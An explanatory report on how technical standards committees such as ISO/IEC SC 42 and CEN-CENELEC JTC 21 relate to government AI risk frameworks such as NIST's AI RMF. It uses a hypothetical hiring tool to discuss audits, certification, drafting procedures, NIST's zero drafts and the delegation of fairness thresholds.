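# How technical standards bodies and government AI risk frameworks work together

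## Standards bodies, government frameworks and the kinds of assessment

Expert committees and government agencies both publish documents on how organisations should manage, test and audit artificial intelligence (AI). The committees write technical standards, and the agencies write what they mostly call risk frameworks. The standards and frameworks overlap considerably and borrow from each other, and lawmakers have begun to refer to both. A company deciding how to handle the risks of its AI products therefore tends to end up with many texts from different sources, with very different legal force.

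Suppose a company sells a hiring tool that reads job applications and ranks the candidates for an employer.

### Law, standard and framework

If the company sells its tool in the European Union, it falls under the EU AI Act. Legislators wrote the Act, and everyone within its scope must comply once its duties apply to them. Public authorities can fine those who don't or take their products off the market. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) explains that AI for employment is in the Act's high-risk class, which has the strictest requirements short of a ban. The paper also notes that a law of this sort may require a fairness assessment without naming the methods, benchmarks or tools for it. The company may therefore know that it has to check its tool for bias but not know which figure to compute, or how large a difference between men and women is too large.

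A standard can supply that kind of detail. It is a document of requirements, methods or guidance that experts in a recognised standards body have agreed on by consensus. The best-known of these bodies is ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. According to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42/WG 1*, ISO is an independent, non-governmental organisation that draws experts from more than 170 member countries, and its standards are voluntary. Nobody punishes the hiring company for ignoring one, but it might lose a customer who wants the standard in the contract, and legislators sometimes attach a legal advantage to following a particular standard. In Europe, legislators take the political decisions and define the goals in a mandatory text, and a standards committee writes the technical documents beneath it, according to *European AI standardization and the AI Act* by Hilding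 and Fischer (2024), two consultants at the Danish standards body.

In a government framework, a public agency tells organisations how to manage AI risk. The agency usually asks for comments but does not need the commenters' agreement. The leading example is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, lists it as non-binding and voluntary. The hiring company could ignore the AI RMF without penalty unless a law or contract named the framework, in which case any penalty would come from that law or contract.

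A document's content is therefore a poor guide to how binding it is. A law, a standard and a framework might each contain nearly the same instruction for the hiring company to record what data it tested its tool on. The consequences of not doing so depend on who issued the text and whether anything binding refers to it.

### The main standards committees

The central committee for international AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. ISO and its counterpart for electrical technology, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), run a joint technical committee on information technology, JTC 1, and SC 42 is its subcommittee for AI. ISO dates SC 42's creation to 2017, and it first met in April 2018. Its members are national standards bodies. The officers listed in ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) include an American chair and Canadian, Irish, Japanese and Chinese heads of working groups. ILNAS's *Technical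 Standardization Data Sheet*, from Luxembourg's standards institute, counts 39 published standards and another 46 projects. The standards include a vocabulary of AI terms (ISO/IEC 22989), guidance on risk management (ISO/IEC 23894) and a standard for how an organisation runs its AI work (ISO/IEC 42001).

To take part in SC 42, the hiring company would have to go through its own country's standards body. Luxembourg, for instance, offers its firms a seat on a national AI committee. According to ILNAS's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), the seat gives them access to both SC 42 and its European counterpart. Other organisations, including the European Commission, the OECD and Consumers International, follow SC 42's work as liaisons, which lets them see its documents.

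The European counterpart is CEN-CENELEC JTC 21. CEN and CENELEC do for Europe roughly what ISO and IEC do for the world, and they set up JTC 21 as their joint committee for AI, with a Danish secretariat, according to CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence*. Under its terms of reference, as given by the German standards body DIN, JTC 21 is to consider adopting international standards such as those of SC 42, and to produce documents that underpin "primarily EU legislation, policies, principles, and values". SC 42 is not tied to a legislature and has no such task. JTC 21 is writing standards for the AI Act because the European Commission asked for them, according to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025).

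The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association that runs its own standards committees, without national delegations. Its AI standards tend to be narrow. Agarwal and Nene describe two. IEEE 7001, from 2021, sets out measurable and testable levels of transparency for autonomous systems, and IEEE 3129, from 2023, gives procedures for testing how robust an AI image recognition service is. The makers of a hiring tool might use the transparency levels to state how much the tool reveals about its workings, but they would have no use for the image tests.

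### NIST and its framework

NIST is part of the US Department of Commerce and specializes in measurement. It calibrates instruments, sells reference materials and provides official time. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that in September 2026 President Trump ordered US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", with the legal definition unchanged. The order explains the names of recent US documents and why an old NIST web page is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017).

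This report treats NIST as the author of a government framework, although people often call its documents standards and Agarwal and Nene list it as a standards organisation alongside IEEE, ISO and IEC. The way NIST wrote the AI RMF resembled standards work. The agency issued a formal request for information, held three workshops and took public comments on a concept paper and two drafts, and NIST (2025) calls the process "consensus-driven, open, transparent, and collaborative". But nobody outside the government had a vote on the final text, and the White House has since been able to order a revision of it, which it could not do with an ISO committee draft. NIST also does not hold the American seat in SC 42, which belongs to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit body.

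NIST published its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* in January 2023, after Congress ordered it in a 2020 law. The framework is meant for organisations of any size in any sector. Its first part explains how to think about risk, which it defines as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad the consequences would be. It also says that a trustworthy system should work reliably and safely, withstand attacks and protect privacy. People should be able to understand the system's output and find out who is responsible for the system, and its makers should keep harmful bias under control.

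The second part contains the Core, which is usually what people mean when they say they "use the AI RMF". The Core has four functions, divided into 19 categories and then 72 subcategories. Each subcategory is a sentence describing an outcome the organisation should achieve. The counts in this table come from NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), and the last column applies one or two subcategories to the hiring tool.

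| Function | Purpose | Categories | Subcategories | What the hiring company might do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Set policies, responsibilities and a culture of risk management | 6 | 19 | Make its executives answerable for decisions about the tool's risks |
| Map | Establish what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong | 5 | 18 | Write down which jobs the tool is for and which discrimination laws apply |
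| Measure | Test for those risks and track them over time | 4 | 22 | Compare how the tool ranks men and women, and record the result |
| Manage | Decide what to do about the risks and respond to incidents | 4 | 13 | Decide whether to release the tool, and keep a way to switch it off |

NIST expects most users to start with Govern, then do Map, and then move back and forth between the functions for as long as the system is in use. The companion Playbook, which is also voluntary, suggests actions for each subcategory.

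The subcategories in NIST's AI RMF give little detail on method. Measure 2.11, for example, amounts to an instruction to evaluate fairness and bias and document the results. A company that turned to NIST because the law didn't specify which fairness metric to compute would still not know. Agarwal and Nene argue that both the AI Act and the AI RMF lack the procedural detail needed to apply them consistently across sectors.

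Profiles are NIST's way of narrowing the Core down. A profile is a selection and adaptation of the Core for a particular purpose, and it comes in a few forms:

- A use-case profile fits the Core to one setting. NIST's own example happens to be hiring.
- A current profile describes how an organisation manages AI risk today, and a target profile describes how it wants to. If the hiring company tests for bias once before release and wants to test every three months, the difference between the two profiles goes into an action plan.
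- A cross-sectoral profile covers something that many industries share, such as large language models, cloud services or procurement. NIST has published one for generative AI.

NIST prescribes no template for any of these, so two companies' hiring profiles need not resemble each other.

No company can get a certificate for following the AI RMF, partly because the framework is so loose. NIST says the listed actions "do not constitute a checklist", and users may choose some subcategories and leave the rest, so two firms could both use the framework in good faith and have little in common. The framework's treatment of acceptable risk is a deeper obstacle. Under Measure 2.6, an organisation should show that a system is safe and that the remaining risk does not exceed its risk tolerance, the amount of risk it is ready to bear. NIST does not set that amount. It refers organisations to existing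 rules in their sector and, where there are none, leaves them to define a reasonable tolerance themselves. In that case, an outside assessor would have to judge a company against a limit the company had set, and a lax limit would be easier to meet.

NIST designed the AI RMF as a catalogue of outcomes instead of a set of uniform requirements, so that it would work under any country's laws and a small firm could adopt only part of it. A consultant can still write a letter saying that a company is "aligned" with the AI RMF, but the letter's value depends on what the consultant chose to examine. As arc42's *NIST AI RMF* explains, ISO/IEC 42001 provides a management system that can lead to a certificate, while NIST's framework provides a process for managing risk.

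### Who checks whom

Say a large employer is thinking of buying the hiring tool and wants evidence that it is sound. The cheapest evidence is an internal evaluation, in which the organisation that builds or uses a system assesses it. The developer's engineers know the tool best and can see all of its data, but they also want it to ship. NIST addresses that conflict in Measure 1.3 by calling for internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system "and/or independent assessors". Because of the "and/or", a company can comply by using an expert from another department, without any independent assessor. Elsewhere NIST goes a little further and recommends, though only as an ideal, that the people who verify and validate a system be different from those who test and evaluate it.

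In an external evaluation, the assessor comes from outside the organisation and might be a university group, a specialist firm, a government testing centre or the employer itself. Outside evaluators have less reason to be lenient. They also usually see less, because the company decides how much access to give them unless a law or contract specifies it.

An audit systematically checks evidence against stated criteria and ends in findings. Insiders or outsiders can carry one out, and the stated criteria distinguish it from other evaluations. Suppose testers report that a hiring tool shortlists 30% of male applicants and 22% of equally qualified women. An auditor can compare that test result with the company's written policy, and has a finding if the policy allows a gap of only five percentage points and the records show that managers released the tool anyway. Without agreed criteria, an outside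 expert can still study the tool and give an opinion, but the employer will have trouble comparing it with another expert's opinion of a rival product.

Certification goes one step beyond the audit. An outside certification body states in writing that a company, process or product meets a set of requirements. Because this statement is much shorter than the audit findings, it is convenient for the employer but leaves out information. Certification is one form of conformity assessment, which covers any procedure that shows whether something meets stated requirements. In the least demanding form, the company signs a declaration itself.

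A company normally pays the certification body that assesses it, so someone also has to check the certification body. This check is called accreditation, and it is formal recognition, usually from a national accreditation body, that a certification body is competent to certify. Accreditation bodies need criteria for making that judgement. ISO/IEC JTC 1 records that in late 2022 SC 42 agreed to hold a ballot on a new project to write these criteria for AI, titled requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of AI management systems. Testing laboratories can also be accredited, and NIST runs a programme for this in the United States, but it does not certify AI companies.

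The employer therefore relies on a certificate based on an audit, and an accreditation body vouches for the firm that did the audit. Nobody at the accreditation body has looked at the hiring tool, and depending on the certificate, the auditors may not have tested it either.

### Checking an organisation and checking a system

An audit's scope depends on the subject of the underlying standard. ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard, so it covers how an organisation manages its policies, responsibilities and reviews. An auditor working from it would ask the hiring company who is responsible for AI risk, how the company assesses that risk and what it does when something goes wrong. An audit on that basis would not establish how well the hiring tool ranks people.

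Other documents deal with the system itself. Among those Agarwal and Nene list, ISO/IEC TS 4213 specifies ways to measure how well a machine learning model classifies cases. For a hiring tool, this could mean measuring how often it rejects a suitable candidate. ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers the robustness of neural networks. India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre has a standard for assessing and rating the fairness of AI systems, with a route to certification.

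A check of a company's review process and a test of its product can easily give different results. A company may hold its reviews on schedule, keep careful minutes and still sell a tool that marks women down, while a less careful competitor may happen to sell a fair one. There is still a good argument for checking the organisation, because a test covers only one version of a system and AI developers change their products often. A company that reviews its work regularly should catch problems in the next version as well. But a rejected applicant has dealt only with the tool, so the company's good record-keeping doesn't help her if the tool was unfair.

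In the AI RMF, NIST applies the Govern function to the whole organisation and allows the other three functions to apply to a single system. Its training slides give the examples of a bank using the framework for the facial recognition that signs up its customers and a city government using it for all its AI tools. An employer who hears that the hiring company "follows NIST" may want to ask whether that refers to the whole organisation or a single system.

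## How standards committees and government agencies use each other's drafts

An ISO/IEC standard on, say, how to document the data behind a hiring tool can take more than four years to write, while an agency such as NIST can produce guidance on the same subject in a few months. Committees and agencies save work by borrowing each other's text, sometimes while it is still a draft. A government that gets its wording into an international standard early can also influence rules in other countries.

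### From proposal to published standard

The ISO/IEC Directives (2026), the rulebook for all ISO and IEC committees, set out the procedure. The voters are national standards bodies, with one vote each. Bodies that sign up to work actively in a committee are its participating members, or P-members, while those that only want to follow the work are observers.

Suppose Canada's standards body wants a standard on documenting hiring data. It fills in a proposal form and attaches a first draft, or at least an outline. The P-members of SC 42, the international AI committee, then vote. Two-thirds of those voting must approve. In a committee with 17 or more P-members, at least five of the approving countries must also name experts to do the work, because countries could otherwise vote for standards that nobody intends to write.

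| Stage | Text | Who decides | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | New work item proposal (NP) | P-members vote | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens it |
| Preparatory | Working draft (WD) | Experts in a working group agree by consensus | No fixed period |
| Committee | Committee draft (CD) | Members comment, and the chair judges whether there is consensus | 8 to 16 weeks for each draft |
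| Enquiry | Enquiry draft (DIS) | All national bodies vote | 12 weeks |
| Approval | Final draft (FDIS) | All national bodies vote | 6 weeks |
| Publication | International Standard | The central office corrects errors and publishes | Up to 6 weeks |

ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". It does not require unanimity. The committee's leaders decide whether an objection counts as sustained opposition. If it does, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but the objector has no veto and can only appeal.

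In the two later ballots, a draft passes if at least two-thirds of the P-members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If only 30 P-members vote on the hiring standard, with 21 in favour and 9 against, the draft meets the first threshold but fails because more than a quarter of the votes are against. If ten countries from outside the committee also vote in favour, only 9 of 40 votes are against and the draft passes. ISO confirms that the second count includes countries that took no part in the drafting, so their votes can decide whether a draft passes.

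After a draft passes the enquiry ballot, the working group can still make technical changes. If it does, the draft normally goes to a final ballot. Otherwise, the committee skips that ballot and publishes the standard. Once the final ballot starts, the working group can no longer make technical changes, and any comments are held for the standard's next review.

At their default lengths, the ballots and the comment period total 38 weeks, excluding time spent drafting and answering comments. A committee could reduce the total to 20 weeks by shortening the first ballot to eight weeks, leaving out the committee draft and avoiding the final ballot. ISO and IEC cancel a project that hasn't reached the approval stage within 36 months of entering the work programme, but they can grant one extension of up to 12 months. A committee that cannot settle the technical issues in time may publish a lesser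 document called a Technical Specification. ISO/IEC TS 4213, on measuring how well a model classifies cases, is one such specification. ISO and IEC publish a supplement for JTC 1, SC 42's parent committee (ISO/IEC, 2024), so some details may differ for AI standards. CEN and CENELEC have a European procedure, which they have accelerated for the AI Act.

### How NIST drafts

NIST can publish a document without a ballot. The AI RMF took about eighteen months, from a request for information in July 2021 to publication in January 2023, but NIST has written shorter documents much faster. It released a draft of its plan for promoting AI standards abroad on 29 April 2024, with comments due by 2 June. It revised the draft in response to 57 comments and approved the final text on 25 July, less than three months after the draft came out (NIST, 2024).

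Outsiders can also reach NIST more easily than SC 42. A job applicant who thinks a hiring tool treated her unfairly can email NIST about a draft, but she would have to work through her national standards body or a liaison organisation to influence SC 42. However, an ISO committee must respond to every comment it receives during the committee and enquiry stages, and a national body that dislikes the response can vote against the draft. NIST is faster because its staff alone decide what to do with comments, but this means the applicant has no vote.

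### Borrowing in both directions

The AI RMF contains a fair amount of ISO text. NIST adapted its description of an AI system from a 2019 OECD recommendation and from ISO/IEC 22989, SC 42's vocabulary of AI terms. It took its definition of social responsibility from ISO 26000, a general standard on the subject, and its definitions of sustainability and professional responsibility from ISO/IEC TR 24368, a technical report on AI ethics. As a result, the hiring company can work out once whether its ranking software counts as an AI system, and the answer will probably hold under both NIST's framework and SC 42's standards.

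NIST also wants international standards to incorporate its AI RMF, which it argues in its account of its standards work will "further the Framework's value". Its roadmap for the AI RMF makes alignment with international standards a priority and lists specific ones, including "ISO/IEC DIS 42001" and "ISO/IEC NP 42005". "DIS" means the first was then at the enquiry stage, and "NP" means the second was only a proposal, so NIST was planning around texts that national bodies could still change or reject. There was less risk in one of its first crosswalks, the tables that match a framework to a standard, because it used the final draft of ISO/IEC 23894, when technical changes were no longer possible.

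In 2024, NIST finished *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* in three months. It wanted to encourage other countries to develop and use consensus standards for AI, on subjects that could include terminology, data handling, verification and risk management. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had called for the plan, and staff from the Commerce Department, the State Department and the US Agency for International Development contributed to it. ANSI (2024) submitted a joint response from the standards community. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts (2025) reissued the plan that April with minor editorial updates. Both administrations apparently saw some advantage in working through international committees.

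### Zero drafts

A zero draft is a text that NIST writes in the form of a standard and offers to a standards body as the starting point for a new project. NIST announced a pilot in March 2025 because, it says, standards bodies are slow compared with AI development and many people with relevant expertise never join a committee. Under the pilot, those people can send comments to NIST or invite it to a listening session, and NIST works their views into the draft before the committee receives it.

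NIST initially offered four topics. According to Dunietz's *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, a set of NIST slides, it took up two: public documentation of AI datasets and models, and testing and evaluation. It left the other two for later, a map of AI concepts and terms, and technical measures against the risks of synthetic content.

Progress has been slower than the word "accelerate" in the project's title might suggest. NIST published an outline, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), in July 2025 and another, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025), in September. It released a full public draft on documentation in July 2026, sixteen months after the announcement, took comments until 16 September, and described the next revision as "possibly final". The testing draft was still an outline at the end of July. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on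 New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports that NIST released a draft on evaluation in August, but it is unclear whether NIST intends this to be the second zero draft.

Neither text had gone to a standards body by the end of July 2026, and there is no sign of a submission since. The documentation draft still has to pass through INCITS/AI, the private-sector committee that represents the United States in SC 42. If INCITS/AI proposes it and SC 42 accepts it, the ordinary procedure begins. A project accepted in early 2027 would have until early 2030 to reach the approval stage, unless it received an extension. A good first draft should shorten the working-draft stage and perhaps reduce the number of committee drafts, but it does not shorten the ballots.

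NIST has tried to make the text easy for SC 42 to accept. In *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) follow ISO's drafting conventions, using "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. They explain that a "shall" in the draft has no regulatory force and only sets out what someone must do to truthfully claim to follow the document. They plan to take the definitions of AI system, AI model and dataset from ISO/IEC 22989, an SC 42 standard, so if the project succeeds, the resulting standard will include some of SC 42's own wording. ISO and IEC would hold the copyright in it.

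Amironesei and Dunietz expect NIST to contribute heavily but to be "just one voice among many" once the draft reaches the committees. The outline on testing contains a similar assurance that NIST will have no more influence over the standard than a typical contributor. That is a fair description of the voting, in which NIST has no seat of its own, but it probably understates the advantage of writing the first draft.

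CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports that the Center, an American advocacy group, asked NIST for clearer guidance on documenting whole AI systems. For a hiring tool, a whole system would include the filters and settings around the model that scores applicants, and these may well affect who gets an interview. The July 2026 draft covers only datasets and models. Amironesei and Dunietz explain that documentation practices for whole systems are less mature and that little has been written about them, and they ask reviewers how to widen the scope without covering entire systems. This is reasonable for a first standard, but if SC 42 accepts the project with its present scope, ISO/IEC rules require a two-thirds vote of P-members to expand it. Adding system-level documentation at that stage would take far more support than persuading NIST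 through comments on the draft.

Business groups have fewer complaints. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) called the zero draft process "thoughtful and inclusive" and repeated its support for voluntary, industry-led standards.

### Rules that push governments towards standards

NIST looks for a standards body to take up its documentation guidance, which it could publish on its own, partly because of the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995. The Act requires US federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies to carry out their policies, unless doing so would conflict with other law or be impractical. An agency that chooses to write its own standard must explain why to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies.

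OMB Circular A-119 gives agencies detailed instructions on working with voluntary consensus bodies, which it describes by their procedures: openness, a balance of interests, due process, a right of appeal, and consensus. It encourages agency staff to take part in these bodies as equal members, without dominating them. NIST's promise to act as an ordinary contributor in SC 42 is consistent with that policy.

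If a federal department buys a hiring tool and wants a method for measuring the tool's error rates, it should first look for a suitable consensus standard. This duty has limited effect for AI because in many areas no suitable standard exists yet, and an agency can hardly use one that a committee is still writing. The Act also did not stop NIST from writing the AI RMF, since Congress specifically ordered it. But the Act and the circular favor a published standard over an agency's own text, which gives agencies a reason to help write the standard.

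International trade law puts similar pressure on other governments. Article 2.4 of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers technical regulations, which are binding requirements for products. When a member country writes one, it must use any relevant international standard that exists or is about to be completed as a basis. The country may depart from the standard if the standard would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

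This rule has had consequences outside AI. The European Union once reserved the name "sardines" for a single species of fish, although a voluntary international food standard let sellers use the name for other species with a suitable qualifier. Peru, which exported one of those other species, complained to the WTO, and in 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the EU.

The reach of Article 2.4 is less certain for AI. The agreement covers goods, so it applies much more clearly to a robot with an AI system inside it than to a hiring tool that an employer uses through a website. A voluntary framework like the AI RMF isn't a technical regulation. Where the rule does apply, the words "completion is imminent" could cover a standard in its final ballot, and a country that dislikes the text has a strong reason to contest it in the committee instead of waiting to write its own law.

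### China's standards committee

In China, the same state-directed committee writes technical standards and a national AI safety framework. The National Technical Committee on Cybersecurity (TC260) belongs to the system run by the Standardization Administration of China, a government body. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, guides the committee's work. Companies and universities supply experts, as they do elsewhere. TC260 published its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later.

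The arrangement makes it easy to connect a broad policy to a specific test. In 2023 Chinese regulators issued interim measures that require some providers of public generative AI services to carry out a security assessment. In February 2024 TC260 published a document with figures for that assessment. For instance, a provider should check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand and find at least 96% of them acceptable. The AI RMF has no comparable figures. A revised version of the TC260 document took effect as a recommended national standard in November 2025.

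A provider in China therefore knows fairly precisely what to measure. But "acceptable" includes compliance with the state's rules on political content, and the regulator that enforces those rules also guides the committee, so a company that thinks the test measures the wrong thing can't take its objection to an independent committee. In SC 42, by contrast, China's standards body has one vote and has to persuade the other members.

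### The revision of the AI RMF

American politics can also influence NIST documents. NIST reports that the White House's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 directed the agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the AI RMF.

The revision seems to have been slow. In August 2026, more than a year after the order, NIST's website still listed a revised version as "in progress" and presented the 2023 text as an excerpt from version 1.0. Some vendors advertise an "AI RMF 2.0", but NIST's notice includes neither that version number nor a date. A company using the framework should treat the 2023 text as current until NIST publishes a new version.

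Three parts of the AI RMF seem most exposed to the order. One category under Govern gives priority to diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce that manages AI risk, so the order clearly covers it. Measure 2.12 covers assessing the environmental impact of training and running AI models, which is close to climate change but not the same. Measure 2.11, on fairness and bias, matters most for the hiring tool. Discrimination law would apply to the tool whatever NIST did with that subcategory, but if NIST read the order broadly, a company that relied on the AI RMF to organise its bias testing would lose a prompt to do it.

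The order does not apply to the ISO texts that NIST borrowed from. The definition of sustainability in ISO/IEC TR 24368, for example, mentions environmental aspects and will stay in that report even if NIST drops it. The United States would have to persuade other countries in SC 42 to remove it. Because international standards change slowly, a government that wants its policy to outlast the next election has some reason to put it into one, although mistakes are also hard to correct there.

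The Plan also led NIST to write a report on how to handle attacks on AI systems and harm from their misuse or malfunction. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces the report, which NIST wrote after a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants. NIST also intends to update its existing guidelines on cybersecurity incidents.

### CAISSI and the White House

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. On 12 October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director.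 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier.

On 8 November the Associated Press published a fuller account, which ABC News ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House arrangement was informal. The centre's annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It had no permanent leader. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre had also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

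Critics of the new reporting line worry that political appointees could influence decisions about cybersecurity or biological weapons, or that the centre might soften its findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, argued that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts should do such work.

There is also a case for the arrangement. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leadership closer to where the administration makes AI decisions. CAISSI has a part in the administration's framework for testing advanced systems before release, and a warning about a dangerous model is of little use if it reaches the responsible officials late. Other supporters told the Associated Press that closer ties could bring the centre more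 prominence and perhaps more money. Extra money would matter to a centre with a budget of $10 million.

Neither news report describes a finding that the White House changed or suppressed, so the critics' fear is unconfirmed. The timing doesn't settle the matter either. Congress learned of the halt in publishing in August, some months after Lutnick's reported invitation and during the leadership turnover, and either could explain it. The White House did not respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. Whatever its cause, the halt makes standards work harder, because a committee choosing between test methods would benefit from seeing how they performed on real systems.

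NIST kept issuing draft guidance throughout November. On 9 November, the day after the Associated Press story, NIST (2026) published a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, with comments due by 18 December, and said that the taxonomy should inform other standards. On 24 November, CAISSI asked for comments by 22 February 2027 on a draft announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the extra ability that people gain at a task from using an AI system. The centre was still publishing advice on how to evaluate AI systems about three months after Congress began asking about its missing reports on particular systems.

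## Deciding which questions to leave to a standards committee

A legislature that wants to rely on a technical standard must first decide which questions to leave to the committee that writes it. If the law leaves a question open, a standards committee, a regulator, the company that sells the product, or a judge may later settle it. For the hiring tool, a lawmaker might face three such questions: what file format the tool should use to log its decisions, how the company should measure its accuracy, and how much more often it may wrongly reject women than men.

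### A log format, an accuracy method and an error gap

A legislature can easily leave the log file format to a standards committee. Inspectors want to open every company's logs with the same software, so companies should all use one format, and it hardly matters which. But how long a company must keep the logs and whether a rejected applicant may see her own entry have little to do with formats. Keeping logs for longer helps an applicant who sues late, but it somewhat reduces the privacy of everyone else in the file. A legislature that delegated all of "logging" would also delegate those two questions.

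Accuracy is harder to leave to a committee. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 50 of them are suitable. A tool that rejects everybody is 95% accurate but useless. Statisticians on a committee would notice this and ask for two counts, one of suitable people rejected and one of unsuitable people shortlisted. They also know how large a test sample should be. But if they want to combine the two counts into one score, they have to decide how many wasted interviews are as bad as one wrongly rejected applicant. They can't work this out from statistics, because it means weighing employers' expense against applicants' lost chances. The committee must also define "suitable". If the test data only record whom managers hired in the past, a tool can score well by repeating the managers' prejudices.

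Setting the error gap is mostly a choice of values, starting with what to equalise. Suppose the test data contain 1,000 men and 1,000 women, with 500 of the men and 200 of the women labelled suitable. In both groups, the tool shortlists 80% of the suitable people and 10% of the unsuitable ones.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable people shortlisted | 400 of 500 | 160 of 200 |
| Unsuitable people shortlisted | 50 of 500 | 80 of 800 |
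| Share of the whole group shortlisted | 45% | 24% |
| Share of the shortlist that is unsuitable | 11% | 33% |

The tool is fair when measured by error rates, which are identical for men and women, but it shortlists men almost twice as often, and a third of the women it shortlists are unsuitable. With these labels, no adjustment to the tool can equalise all three measures. Meding (2025), in *It's complicated*, reviews the research on such conflicts and notes that fairness metrics contain moral norms. A company free to choose among the metrics can pick the one that makes its system look fair, a practice known as "fairness hacking".

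Once the measure is chosen, someone must still decide how large a gap to allow. Suppose the tool rejects 20% of suitable men and 25% of suitable women. If 10,000 suitable women apply in a year, 500 of them miss out on an interview because of the five-point gap. An engineer can estimate how much overall accuracy the company would lose by halving the gap, but has no special authority to decide whether those 500 women should miss out.

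The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias and take appropriate steps against it (Article 10), and it requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable" (Article 9). It sets no numerical limit for either. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, conclude that the Act in effect leaves many of its difficult normative questions to bodies whose expertise is mainly technical. Older discrimination law doesn't set a numerical limit either, because judges decide case by case whether an employer has justified indirect discrimination by showing a legitimate aim and appropriate means.

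Public authorities can set numerical thresholds themselves. In 1978, US federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb for hiring: they would generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A tool that shortlists 30% of men and 22% of women would fall below that threshold, because the women's rate is about 73% of the men's. The rule is crude and concerns selection rates instead of errors, but officials set it, and the public knew they were responsible for it.

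### The argument against delegation

Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius objected to the AI Act's reliance on standards in 2021, when the Act was still a proposal. Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act*, cite them for the concern that the resulting standards may favour the large companies the Act is meant to regulate over citizens and small firms. Put together with what later critics have added, the argument runs roughly like this:

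1. Thresholds in a standard decide who bears harm.
2. Nobody elected the committee that sets them.
3. Industry fills most of the committee's seats.
4. So the public loses control over who bears harm.

A standards committee may never set a threshold, even if the law leaves that decision to it. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the European AI committee JTC 21, has said that standards bodies tend to focus on process more than on specific outcomes, and that this makes outcomes harder to enforce. Davis and Schmidt find that the existing specification on unwanted bias, ISO/IEC TS 12791, avoids the contested question of what bias is and how much mitigation is enough. This offers little comfort to applicants, because the company picks its own limit if neither the law nor the standard limits the gap in outcomes between groups.

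*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) calls the AI Act the most democratically authorised AI regulation in the world, but objects that CEN and CENELEC turn its requirements on fairness and human oversight into specifications without any such authorisation. Defenders correctly answer that nobody has to use a standard, and a company may prove in some other way that it complies with the Act. But the law presumes that a company following a harmonised standard complies with the requirements it covers, so most companies will probably take that route. More importantly, the standard is voluntary only for the company, and a job applicant rejected by an AI hiring tool has no say in which standard its maker followed.

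Defenders also point out that the European Commission reviews the result. In February 2026, the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers. It also said that about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards in February 2025 and found problems with their level of detail, scope and structure. The final review will use a checklist that covers, for example, whether the tests are reproducible and whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices. After the Commission publishes a reference to a standard, member states and the European Parliament can still object, and the Commission can then withdraw the reference.

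These checks are substantial, but the review is weakest on the questions the legislature left most open. The Commission also told the Ombudsman that it may not interfere in a standard's technical content as long as the text was properly developed and matches the law. If JTC 21 chose a method that made a useless tool count as accurate, a reviewer could reject it under the Act's accuracy requirement. But a reviewer who objected to JTC 21 allowing a five-point gap between men and women would have only words such as "acceptable" and "appropriate" to compare it with.

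People usually defend delegation by arguing that legislators know too little about AI and work too slowly. Davis and Schmidt accept much of this, arguing that a law written in general terms can leave the details to more agile bodies. The argument from expertise holds for logs and for most of the accuracy method. Experts can also inform the choice of error gap without making that choice themselves.

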